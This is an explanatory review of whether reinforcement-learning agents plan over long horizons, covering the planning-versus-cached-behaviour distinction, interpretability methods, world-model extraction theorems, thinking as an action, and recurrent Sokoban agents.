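# Whether AI agents plan over long horizons, and how planning emerges under reinforcement learning

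## What it means for an agent to plan

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by forming possible sequences of future actions and judging them by their predicted consequences. Older programs planned because programmers wrote the search into them. A classical chess program, for example, tries out moves on an internal copy of the board and compares the resulting positions. Many current agents are neural networks with no built-in search, whose behaviour was shaped by rewards during training. Whether any of them learned to plan, and how far ahead, is an empirical question. It also matters in practice, because people now give such agents tasks that run for hours.

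### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one and returns a number called the reward. In a maze, the state might be the agent's square, the actions might be moves in the four directions, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy a little more broadly, as a mapping from the task and the whole history of observations and actions to probabilities over actions. This definition suits agents that see only part of their surroundings and have to remember the rest.

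Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. As a rule of thumb, $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ suits an agent that expects to go on for about T steps, so 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. But $\gamma$ is not a reliable measure of an agent's foresight. One reason for discounting is that it makes learning less noisy, and researchers generally drop it when they evaluate the trained agent (Jensen, 2023, *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*).

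A value function gives the expected return from a state, for an agent that follows a given policy. Its more useful cousin, written $Q(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. For the best policy, in an environment without chance, the values obey a recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. The recursion doubles as a learning rule. After each step the algorithm moves the stored value of the action a little towards the right-hand side. The first time the agent stumbles on the exit, only the last action before it gains in value. On a later visit the action before that one gains, because it now leads to a square with a high stored value, and so on back to the start. Jensen shows the process in a small grid with a cliff (100 points lost for falling off, 50 gained at the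 goal, 1 lost for every other step): over training, the error signal moves from the goal back along the path.

An agent that learns in this way is model-free. It has no built-in model of its environment and no built-in search. A model-based agent has a world model, meaning something that predicts how the environment changes when an action is taken, and uses it to work out what to do. (The term is a loose one. Zhu counts video generators and learned simulators among the things that people call world models, and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.)

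A model-free agent needs a lot of experience but very little computation when it acts. A model-based agent can often learn from less experience, but it needs more computation at every decision because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with depth. With four possible moves per step, there are about a billion sequences of 15 steps. Practical planners therefore usually stop at some depth and use a stored value for whatever lies beyond it, so finding stored values in an agent does not rule out planning.

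### Three conditions

Reinforcement-learning researchers have mostly reserved the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model. MuZero, which runs a tree search over a model that it has learned, is the usual example. On that usage a model-free agent cannot plan by definition, and there is nothing left to investigate. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore loosen the requirement. They take a plan to be a sequence of potential future actions, and count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

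1. it forms plans;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

The agent can make its predictions by any means, such as a separate simulator or learned weights that nobody designed for prediction.

The second condition is the most demanding. A network that picks its present move using information about its next few moves, without comparing alternatives, is doing look-ahead, which falls short of planning. The third condition excludes a network that represents its future path only as a by-product and bases its actions on something else. The definition covers only what happens when the agent chooses an action. Bush and colleagues deliberately leave out background planning, in which a world model generates imagined experience beforehand and a model-free policy learns from it. An agent trained this way may later act without looking ahead.

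In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) measure planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its internal mechanism. They doubt that a definition of planning should exclude a network trained to imitate a planner with near-perfect fidelity. This view has some merit, because it is hard to see how a network could match a planner's choices over a large enough variety of problems without computing something similar. But near-perfect fidelity can only be established on the problems tested. To predict what an agent will do in a situation unlike those, it seems more useful to know the mechanism, and the three conditions are the better guide.

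### A short route and a long one

The main rival explanation for behaviour that looks planned is cached behaviour, in which the agent chooses actions from learned values or rules without considering future actions when it makes the choice.

An agent starts at a fork where the left corridor reaches the goal in 15 steps and the right corridor in 17. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The agent stores its values in a table with one row per square. After enough training, the row for the fork holds 0.86 for left and 0.84 for right, so the agent goes left. It only compares these two numbers and doesn't consider the corridors or the goal, but the numbers reflect the distant reward because of earlier training. To an observer, the agent looks far-sighted because it heads straight for a reward many steps away.

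A planner with a map of the same grid simulates taking each corridor, finds that the goal is 15 steps away by the left and 17 by the right, and also goes left. Because both agents behave the same way in this grid, watching them there can't distinguish them.

Now suppose someone builds a wall across the left corridor, just past its ninth square, and marks it on the planner's map. The planner simulates the left corridor, finds no reward, and turns right on its first step. The other agent's table still holds 0.86 for left and 0.84 for right, so that agent turns left and walks nine squares to the wall. There the stored value of going forward is 0.94, since the goal used to be six steps away. The correct figure is now 0.77, because the agent must go nine steps back and 17 round the other way. If training is over and the table is frozen, the agent pushes against the wall until the episode ends.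 If it is still learning, each failed push lowers the stored value by at most one per cent, and the correction then has to spread back to the fork square by square as the agent moves repeatedly back and forth.

The comparison is this clear only because the planner knew about the wall. With an out-of-date map, it would have turned left as well. The difference would then have appeared after the first bump, when the planner would have corrected its map once, made one new plan, and taken a 26-step detour.

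Psychologists use tests of the same design on people. In a experiment published in 2017 by Momennejad and colleagues, one starting point led through a chain of states to \$10 and another led to \$1. Some participants then learned that the two payments had swapped. Others learned that the links in the middle had swapped, so the starting point that used to lead to \$10 now led to \$1. Both changes reversed which starting point was better. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), a model-based learner should switch its choice in both cases. A purely model-free learner should switch in neither, because it has only the old values of the starting points to go on.

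The successor representation lies between model-free and model-based methods. It stores, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state later on, and multiplies those expected visits by the rewards to get a value. If the rewards change, the agent can recompute its values at once without simulating the future, though Jensen shows that such an agent can miss a large new reward in a place its old policy rarely visited. If the links between states change, the stored visits are out of date and standard versions of the method fail. Adapting to a moved reward is therefore weak evidence of planning, and closing a route is a stricter test.

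Even the stricter test can be partly passed without planning. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) recounts that people adapted better to swapped payments than to swapped links, but still adapted somewhat to swapped links. The paper reproduces this partial success in simulation with a probabilistic successor representation that never replays past experience, so stored predictions alone can produce some adaptation to a changed route.

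Training history is a bigger problem. Suppose the agent is a neural network that sees the whole grid, and that during training the wall was sometimes in the left corridor, sometimes in the right, and sometimes absent. The network will learn from reward to turn right when the wall is on the left. It stores one response for each of the three situations, so in the test it turns right at its first step, just as the planner does.

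When the training cases vary more, the network can't memorise them all, but it can learn rules that carry over to new ones. Guez and colleagues trained several networks on 32 by 32 grids, placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles at random in every episode. A plain convolutional network (a standard image-processing design with no memory from one step to the next) solved 3% of the grids after one million training steps and 90% after ten million. Their own recurrent design, which Bush and colleagues later examined as it played the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, reached 99%. Because the obstacles were random in training, closing a route only gives either network another random grid. The plain network may have reached 90% by learning local rules that usually work, or by computing something close to a search for a route.

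Jensen describes a case that poses an even greater problem for behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues (2018) used model-free training on a recurrent network, over many tasks with a common structure, and then froze its weights. The network still adapted within each new task through its changing internal state, and it showed the "model-based" pattern on a task that researchers commonly use to tell model-based learners from model-free ones. Here too the mechanism is unclear, because the network might have learned to simulate outcomes or to apply a compact rule for this family of tasks. Passing a test is stronger evidence of planning when the test departs further from anything in training, but the size of that departure is hard to establish for agents with very broad training.

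### Looking inside

Researchers can instead examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. They mostly use three tools to do this.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations $g$, and labels each case with the fact, such as which corridor the agent later takes. Training fits one vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score $w_k^\top g$. The classifier is kept simple so that it can do little of the computation itself. Bush and colleagues add a control, a second probe that takes the raw observation as input instead of the activations. If the second probe does equally well, the fact could already be read from the observation, and the network need not have computed it.

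A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. A probe that predicts the twelfth square of the right-hand corridor may also have detected only the coming turn, because any agent about to turn right at the fork will soon pass through that square, whether it planned to or not.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the grid with and without the wall, and saves the activations from the first run. The researcher then runs the network on the second grid again, replacing the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the agent now turns right although the left corridor is open, the activations at that place carry information that makes the difference between the two choices, and the rest of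 the network acts on it. The test leaves open what that information is, because "the left corridor is blocked further on" and "turn right" would have the same effect on the first step. Using two grids that call for the same first step but different later ones helps distinguish these possibilities.

Bush and colleagues use a method closely related to patching. They take the vector that a probe has learned for some answer, add it to the activations, $g' = g + w_k$, and watch whether the agent behaves as if that answer were true. This connects probing with intervention, because the direction they change is the same one the probe reads. As a control, they add vectors from random, untrained probes. Too large a change takes the activations outside anything the network normally produces, and we can learn little from odd behaviour after that.

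Ablation removes part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see what the agent can no longer do. If the agent starts walking into dead ends without some component but still moves normally down open corridors, that is decent evidence that it needs the component to avoid dead ends. If all of the agent's behavior breaks down, the result is much less informative, because almost any large enough ablation would cause that. A result of no change is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may take over the component's job.

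A probe can support the first condition, that the agent contains something like a plan. Patching and ablation provide evidence about the third, that the plan affects behaviour. The second, that the agent evaluates plans, is the hardest to show because a researcher has to find a candidate plan, find the prediction of where it leads, and show that changing the prediction changes which plan the agent keeps. None of the three tools can do this on its own, and the evidence for evaluation tends to be weaker than for the other two conditions.

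### Three claims to keep apart

Saying that an agent plans is different from saying that it completes long tasks or that it pursues a goal, though the three claims are easy to confuse. The fork is enough to distinguish them.

The agent with the table completes a 15-step task without planning. A planner that searches only ten steps ahead, with no stored values for what lies beyond, forms and compares plans at every move but fails the task, because none of its plans reaches a reward and it has no reason to prefer either corridor. For language-model agents, researchers commonly express success on long tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability. A long horizon could come from planning, from a large stock of cached routines, or from the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives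 it tools, memory and repeated turns.

Planning is also different from pursuing a goal. Goal-directedness is how far an agent uses its abilities to bring about a particular outcome. The agent stuck at the wall could walk back and take the other corridor but doesn't, which is evidence that it had habits that used to lead to the goal rather than pursuing the goal in any strong sense. Yet an agent with cached rules for enough situations could reach the same outcome from almost anywhere, with or without the wall, and would score as highly goal-directed without planning anything. Conversely, a planner may search for a way to reach whatever target the user last entered, yet have no outcome that it pursues from one task to the next.

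## What theory says about long-horizon success and planning

An agent can reach one goal in one grid using a table of stored values. An agent that can pursue thousands of different goals, many of them with several parts, seems to need more, probably a model of how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991, saying that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and acting without any internal representation.

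*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) responds to Brooks by proving that an agent that does well on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. The theorem concerns what an agent knows, and the further argument needed to show that the agent plans is weaker.

### What a capable agent must know

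The theorem applies to a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The process has no reward or discount factor because the agent receives goals instead. Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent has at least two actions and sees the full state, that the transition probabilities stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

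A simple goal is a condition on the state and action that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal combines several simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth $n is the number of simple goals it contains. A composite goal is met by completing any one of several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by carrying out a repair step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

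The agent is a policy that takes in the history so far and a goal, and returns one definite action. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy: on every goal up to depth $n$, it must succeed with at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable probability. If the best policy achieves some goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ has to achieve it at least 54% of the time. For any such agent with $n > 1$, the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

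$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.053 for goals of depth 201, so making the goals about four times as deep halves it. Deeper goals can also offset a poor success rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, has a bound of 0.158 at depth 201 and needs a depth of about 1,800 to reach 0.053. For a rare transition with probability 0.01, however, the bound at depth 201 and $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0105, slightly more than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the transition can happen at all.

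### Goals that work as bets

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often a transition will happen. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. The robot's composite goal is to either turn left and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open on more than $k$. After turning, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing, so it can't influence how many of the pushes open the door.

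With $k = 2$, "at most two" has probability 0.38 and "more than two" has probability 0.62, so the best policy turns right. With $k = 3$, "at most three" has probability 0.65 and "more than three" has probability 0.35, so the best policy turns left. A researcher who tries the goal with each $k$ in turn sees the choice switch at $k = 3$ and gets an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong $k$, but $\delta$ limits how far off it can be. With $\delta = 0.1$ it still has to turn right at $k = 2$, because turning left would succeed with probability 0.38 and it needs at least 0.56. With $\delta = 0.5$ it could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. More pushes narrow the range. A goal with $N$ pushes has depth $2N+1$, so the depths of 51 and 201 above correspond to 25 and 100 pushes. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and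 outcome yields the whole transition function. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it could be run on an agent whose weights are private.

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the transition probabilities from a myopic agent, even a perfect one. A myopic agent's goals must all be met immediately after its first action, so it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal in that environment, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

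They also tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With 500 steps, the average error in the extracted model was 0.171 when the goals went to depth 10 and 0.155 when they went to depth 600. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same depths. Nearly all of that improvement came by depth 100, presumably because the remaining error was in the agent's own knowledge. The extraction worked even though the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, which makes the theorem's bound uninformative.

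But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one, but it can't show that model-free agents acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with model-free agents in Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Its extraction method uses the agent's Q-values, which carry more information than the choices alone. Four goals, all defined by fingertip position, were enough to extract an accurate model, which shows that model-free training can put a usable model into a value function, at least for a simple arm. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between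 return and model error. Larger networks may do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that the model makes the agent perform well.

### From knowledge to planning

The main limit, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge, is that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt extracts a causal model from agents that adapt to changed environments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly points out that this theorem doesn't establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

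It's easy to construct an agent that satisfies the proof using only cached behaviour, without planning. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 100 attempts per bet, each combination has about 100 thresholds, so a table of roughly 200,000 stored answers covers the opening move of every bet. To return to the right state after each attempt, the agent needs a second table with 400 entries, which stores an action for each pair of current state and target state. This agent does as well as possible on every goal that the proof uses, and a researcher could extract an accurate model from it.

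One can reply that the theorem, as stated, assumes competence on all goals up to depth $n$, which are too many to store in a table. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) calculates that the number of these goals grows as $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For two states, two actions and depth 2, the formula gives $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. An agent competent on all of these goals would have to compute its answers from something far more compact than a list, and an obvious way to do so is to predict the consequences of candidate actions.

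This seems to me the best theoretical reason to expect planning in very general agents. It is an argument from size, separate from the theorem, and it applies only to agents whose competence is that broad. Even then, the compact mechanism need not be a planner, since a large set of rules that carry over between goals might also work. Cifuentes shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough for extraction. Each goal has only two alternatives: either the transition happens $r$ times in a row, or it fails to happen $m$ times in a row. The number of such goals used in the proof grows only in proportion to $n$. The smaller family strengthens the theorem about knowledge, since weaker agents now fall under it, but makes it less useful as evidence of planning, because fewer goals are easier to cover with stored answers.

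### Randomness and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that act deterministically and observe the full state of their environment. Many trained agents choose actions at random according to learned probabilities, and in most real environments they can observe only part of the state.

For agents that randomize their choices, Cifuentes proves a similar result under the condition that $\delta$ is below one half. Without this condition, an agent could choose every opening move by coin toss and still succeed at least half as often as the best policy on every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 201, it is about 0.079, compared with about 0.053.

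Cifuentes's theorem, which extends the result to hidden states, applies even when every state looks the same and the agent can never tell where it is. A highly competent agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities. After its first move, the agent can meet the proof's goals by acting at random, because there is no deadline and it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action often enough. The agent needs to reason only at the first step, when it decides which side of the bet is more likely.

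A goal can therefore have a depth of 201 and require no foresight in navigation. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent is penalized for taking time. The result also depends on the goals referring to the true states, which the agent can't observe. If the goals referred only to observations, and every state gave the same observation, an agent could be optimal without any information about the transitions between states.

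*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead studies bets on future observations. Even perfect play on single either-or bets doesn't determine the underlying probabilities, because each choice shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Recovering the probabilities requires bets against a range of thresholds. However, an agent does need memory to lose rarely. Suppose two agents reach the same fork, but one passed a window earlier and saw a wall in the left corridor. If an agent's memory were in the same state after both histories, it would place the same bet on reaching the goal by the left corridor and be wrong in one case. An agent that rarely loses such bets must therefore distinguish the two histories in memory, but only where the bets depend on the difference.

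### How far real agents meet the conditions

The result depends mostly on the demanding assumption that the agent is competent, meaning that it does nearly as well as possible on every goal in the set. If it fails completely on one of them, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is infinite, as with the agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short by a clear margin on all the goals in a set, one can construct a wrong world model in which the same behaviour would count as good enough.

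Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over goals, which suits real agents better, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. With an average failure rate of 0.1, Nayebi's bound on the average error never gets below 0.1, however deep the goals are. In an environment with 20 states, transition probabilities average 0.05, so anyone could achieve an average error of 0.05 by guessing zero every time. The average failure rate has to be below 0.05 before the guarantee adds anything in an environment of that size. (The experiment did better than this, so the bound may well be pessimistic.)

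Training on a single reward is a further problem. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for one reward function holds only part of the information about its environment. This is closer to the case of a network trained to win one game. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) relaxes the theorem so that agents using abstract actions, such as "move the red block", need only a partial model for a given distribution of tasks. The relaxed theorem still has to assume competence at tasks of non-trivial depth.

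It is doubtful that the proof's setting fits an agent built on a language model. The proof requires that the agent can return to the same state and try again, perhaps a hundred times, which it can't do after sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. The proof also assumes that the agent pursues the stated goal. *Math for AI safety* points out that when both the goal and the model are unknown, behaviour alone can't determine either, because many pairings of the two fit the same actions.

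A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that the theorem applies to an agent. Time horizons measure success on particular tasks, and the hours a task takes a person are a poor guide to its depth in the sense used here. A coding agent could do well on day-long programming tasks and badly on bets about how often a command will fail. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. It would then fail the competence condition, and the extraction could miss what the model contains.

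### Thinking as an action

None of this explains why reward would teach an agent to stop and work something out before it acts, which is the question Hanna and Corrado (2025) address in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and leave the environment unchanged but lead the agent to act better afterwards. Their main example is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This differs from planning inside a network while it computes a single move, because the policy selects thinking as an action, so the agent can learn when to do it.

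The formal model is the thought MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) is a controlled Markov process with rewards and discounting. A thought MDP adds thought states, written $\tau$, and thought actions that move the agent between them. At each step the agent takes either an environment action, which leaves $\tau$ unchanged, or a thought action, which leaves the environment unchanged and earns no reward. Both kinds of action take one time step, so each discounts later rewards by a factor of $\gamma$. The policy depends on both the environment's state and $\tau$, so each thought state selects a different sub-policy, a different way of behaving in the same environment.

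Hanna and Corrado assume that thought actions have predictable effects, that the agent can always reach some positive reward, and that no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent might think forever to put off a penalty.

In this model, an optimal policy never takes thought actions. Suppose a policy took $k$ of them in some state before taking an environment action $a$. The thoughts would change nothing outside the agent, and the delay would multiply the policy's return by $\gamma^k$. A policy that took $a$ immediately and then continued the same way would get a higher return, so the first policy wasn't optimal.

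Agents in training aren't optimal, however. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, which alternates between working out the values of the present policy and switching, in every state, to whichever action looks best by those values. Let $v(s,\tau)$ and $q(s,\tau,a)$ be the present policy's values for states and for environment actions, which now depend on the thought state too. The improvement step selects a thought action leading to $\tau'$ when

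$$\gamma\, v(s,\tau') > q(s,\tau,a) \quad \text{for every environment action } a$$

The comparison is with the agent's current behavior, so an agent that behaves badly now can gain a lot by switching to a sub-policy that behaves well.

Their example is a corridor of ten squares with the goal at the right-hand end and $\gamma = 0.9$. There are two thought states. In $\tau_0$ the initial policy always walks left, away from the goal, and in $\tau_1$ it always walks right. Take the square five moves from the goal, and let the goal be worth 1. In $\tau_1$ the agent's value is $0.9^5 = 0.59$. In $\tau_0$ it is 0, because the agent never arrives. Now consider what the improvement step does in $\tau_0$:

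| Option in $\tau_0$, five moves from the goal | Value under the initial policy |
|---|---|
| Move left | 0 |
| Move right | 0, because the agent then turns round again |
| Switch to $\tau_1$ | $0.9 \times 0.59 = 0.53$ |

The improved policy thinks first and then walks to the goal. Moving right immediately is better only on the square next to the goal, where its value is 0.90, compared with 0.81 for thinking first.

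At the next iteration, the agent also stops thinking first on the square two moves from the goal. Moving right from there is now worth 0.81, because it leads to a square where the agent goes straight to the goal, while thinking first is worth 0.73. On squares further away, moving right only delays the thinking by a step, so the two options tie. If the policy stays the same when options tie, direct walking spreads outwards by one square per iteration. This agrees with the sequence Hanna and Corrado show. After one iteration the agent thinks and then walks, after four it walks directly when it is near the goal, and after ten it never thinks. By then, the value of the square five moves from the goal has risen from 0.53 to 0.59.

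### What the initial policy has to contain

Switching thought states helps in the corridor only because the initial policy already included a good sub-policy. If the initial policy had walked left in both thought states, switching would have had no value and training would never have selected it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new thought state's value must be at least 11% higher than that of the best available environment action. An agent that thinks several times in a row must gain value with each thought, and it stops when the next gain would no longer offset the discount.

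When an agent learns from samples, thinking can also help it find rewards. Suppose the usual sub-policy reaches the goal in 0.1% of attempts and another does so in 10%. If the agent switches to the better one by chance in 5% of attempts, it reaches the goal that way in 0.5% of attempts, five times as often as with the usual sub-policy. Hanna and Corrado prove that, in deterministic environments, this kind of difference lowers an upper bound on the effective horizon, a measure of how hard a task is for reinforcement learning. A lower bound on difficulty would have been more informative, but it is plausible that such a difference makes the task easier.

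They argue that language models are in the favourable position. Their thought state is the text that isn't part of the answer, and pretraining on large amounts of writing has given them many ways of continuing from different contexts. To test whether a better thought state raises the chance of success, they asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. One set of 1,000 prompts asked for the total directly. Another set of 1,000 also included the sum worked through in stages, up to the last addition.

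| Model | Direct answer | With the working supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 4.9% | 91.5% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Tulu-2-7b | 0.3% | 28.5% |

Accuracy rose in all 11 models, but Hanna and Corrado had written the correct partial sums themselves, which left the model only the last addition. The test shows that a good thought state is valuable to these models, but it doesn't show that they would produce one unaided. Hanna and Corrado did not go on to train them, and an untrained model that wrote wrong partial sums might gain very little from thinking.

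Hanna and Corrado's toy experiment does include training. In a 5 by 5 grid, an agent can move in four directions or output one of the letters A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. They first trained a small transformer (the kind of network used in language models) to imitate an agent that headed for the lower right corner after an A and the upper left corner after a B, and that switched goals at random. They then used a basic policy-gradient method to train it on a task it had never seen, rewarding it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

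The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. A pretrained agent without letters also began to learn, but needed many more rounds of training. This surprised Hanna and Corrado, who found that a few moves in one direction could trigger the same stored behaviour as a letter. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without letters, because they almost never reached the reward. Letters made up about 30% of the successful agent's actions at first and about 15% by the end, or roughly two per 14-step episode. A trained agent output A, walked to the lower right, then output B and walked to the upper left.

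### Where thinking and planning come apart

The proof that optimal agents don't think assumes that the policy can store the best action for every combination of state and thought state. A table can do this for a ten-square corridor, but a transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got fewer than 1% of the sums right when it had to answer immediately. If no setting of a network's weights gives the right answer immediately, the best policy available to that network may always include thinking. I therefore don't expect reasoning text to disappear with more training as it does in the corridor, at least on hard problems. Hanna and Corrado leave the effect of limited capacity open.

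Whether thinking is worthwhile also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ for each token (a word or piece of a word), the discounting from more than 44 tokens of thought would outweigh even the improvement from 0.9% to 95.2%. Long reasoning can be worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is close to 1. At exactly 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward, and the proof that optimal policies avoid thinking no longer holds. The theory also assumes that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for a mathematics problem or a board game but not for driving.

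In this theory, the behavior that reward selects need not be planning. In the grid, outputting A triggers a stored routine for reaching a corner. The agent could have learned to output A and then B by trial and error, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it predicted where that order would lead and compared it with "B, then A". Hanna and Corrado state that their model contains no forward prediction or search. Thinking resembles planning in one respect, since both improve the agent's choice of action in its present situation.

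Whether a language model learns to plan this way depends on what it can already do after pretraining. Human writing includes many passages in which someone lists options, works out where each would lead, and picks one. If a model can already write such passages, and writing them raises its chance of reward, training can reinforce this behavior just as it reinforced the letters in the grid.

The theory is less informative about networks that start from random weights and have no thought actions to choose. Such networks can deliberate only within the computation of each move, where neither theorem applies, so evidence that they plan has to come from experiments. Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans inside one such network, the Sokoban network of Guez and colleagues.

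## Behavioural tests of planning in networks trained by reward

Before Guez and colleagues' work, researchers who wanted model-free training to produce planning usually built the structure of a planner into the network, for instance by arranging its layers like a search tree. Guez and colleagues used only standard components and tested whether reward alone would make the network behave like a planner. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from little data, and do better when given more time before acting. Anyone can test for these behaviours without access to the network's activations, but some form of cached behaviour can also pass each test.

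### A network that reuses its layers

Their main test was Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices. The player earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for placing a box on a target, and loses a little for each step.

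The network is called a DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory is a grid that matches the board. At each update, every location combines its own contents with those of its neighbours and with an encoded picture of the board. The most-studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each move, so it gets nine layers of computation from three layers of weights. The memory persists between moves, so the network can continue an earlier computation.

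After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels. A large feedforward network (a ResNet, which keeps no memory between moves) solved 96%, an agent with built-in 15-step simulations solved 84%, and two networks modelled on planning algorithms solved 57% and 56%. The differences were larger early in training. After 20 million steps, the DRC solved 80% and the ResNet 14%.

To test learning from little data, Guez and colleagues trained agents on only 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, compared with 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one pass per move. They also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with seven. Performance fell by 3.5% for DRC(3,3) and 18.5% for DRC(1,1), compared with 34% for an earlier agent with built-in simulations.

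Good local rules could explain these results without planning, as they could on the random grids. Rules such as "keep boxes out of corners" and "push each box towards the nearest free target" apply to seven boxes as readily as to four, and a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square. The architecture also explains part of the larger network's advantage, since that network again generalised better when Guez and colleagues trained the same two networks to imitate an expert, without reward.

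A stricter control would use pairs of levels in which a box has identical surroundings. The obvious push would be right in one level, but in the other it would block a different box ten moves later. An agent with a separate rule for each box would have to fail one level of each pair. The "medium" levels partly provide this control, because Guez and colleagues kept only levels that a DRC(1,1) had failed ten times with its memory erased before every move. This removes levels that a small memoryless network can solve, but a bigger network may solve the rest with better rules instead of planning.

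### Time to think

The third test gives the agent thinking steps, in which the researcher holds it still at the start of a level while the network processes the same picture several times. With up to ten thinking steps, Guez and colleagues' DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. Bush and colleagues, who later decoded plans from a DRC agent's activations, tested their agent on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels and also found that it solved more with thinking steps.

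Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3), which solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps. Six thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but beyond 16 steps it fell slightly. Levels that needed more thinking tended to have longer optimal solutions. In the levels that the agent solved only with the six steps, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one of these levels, it pushed a box one square to the right, then cut off a third box while moving a second to its target. With time to think, it placed the second box first and solved the level.

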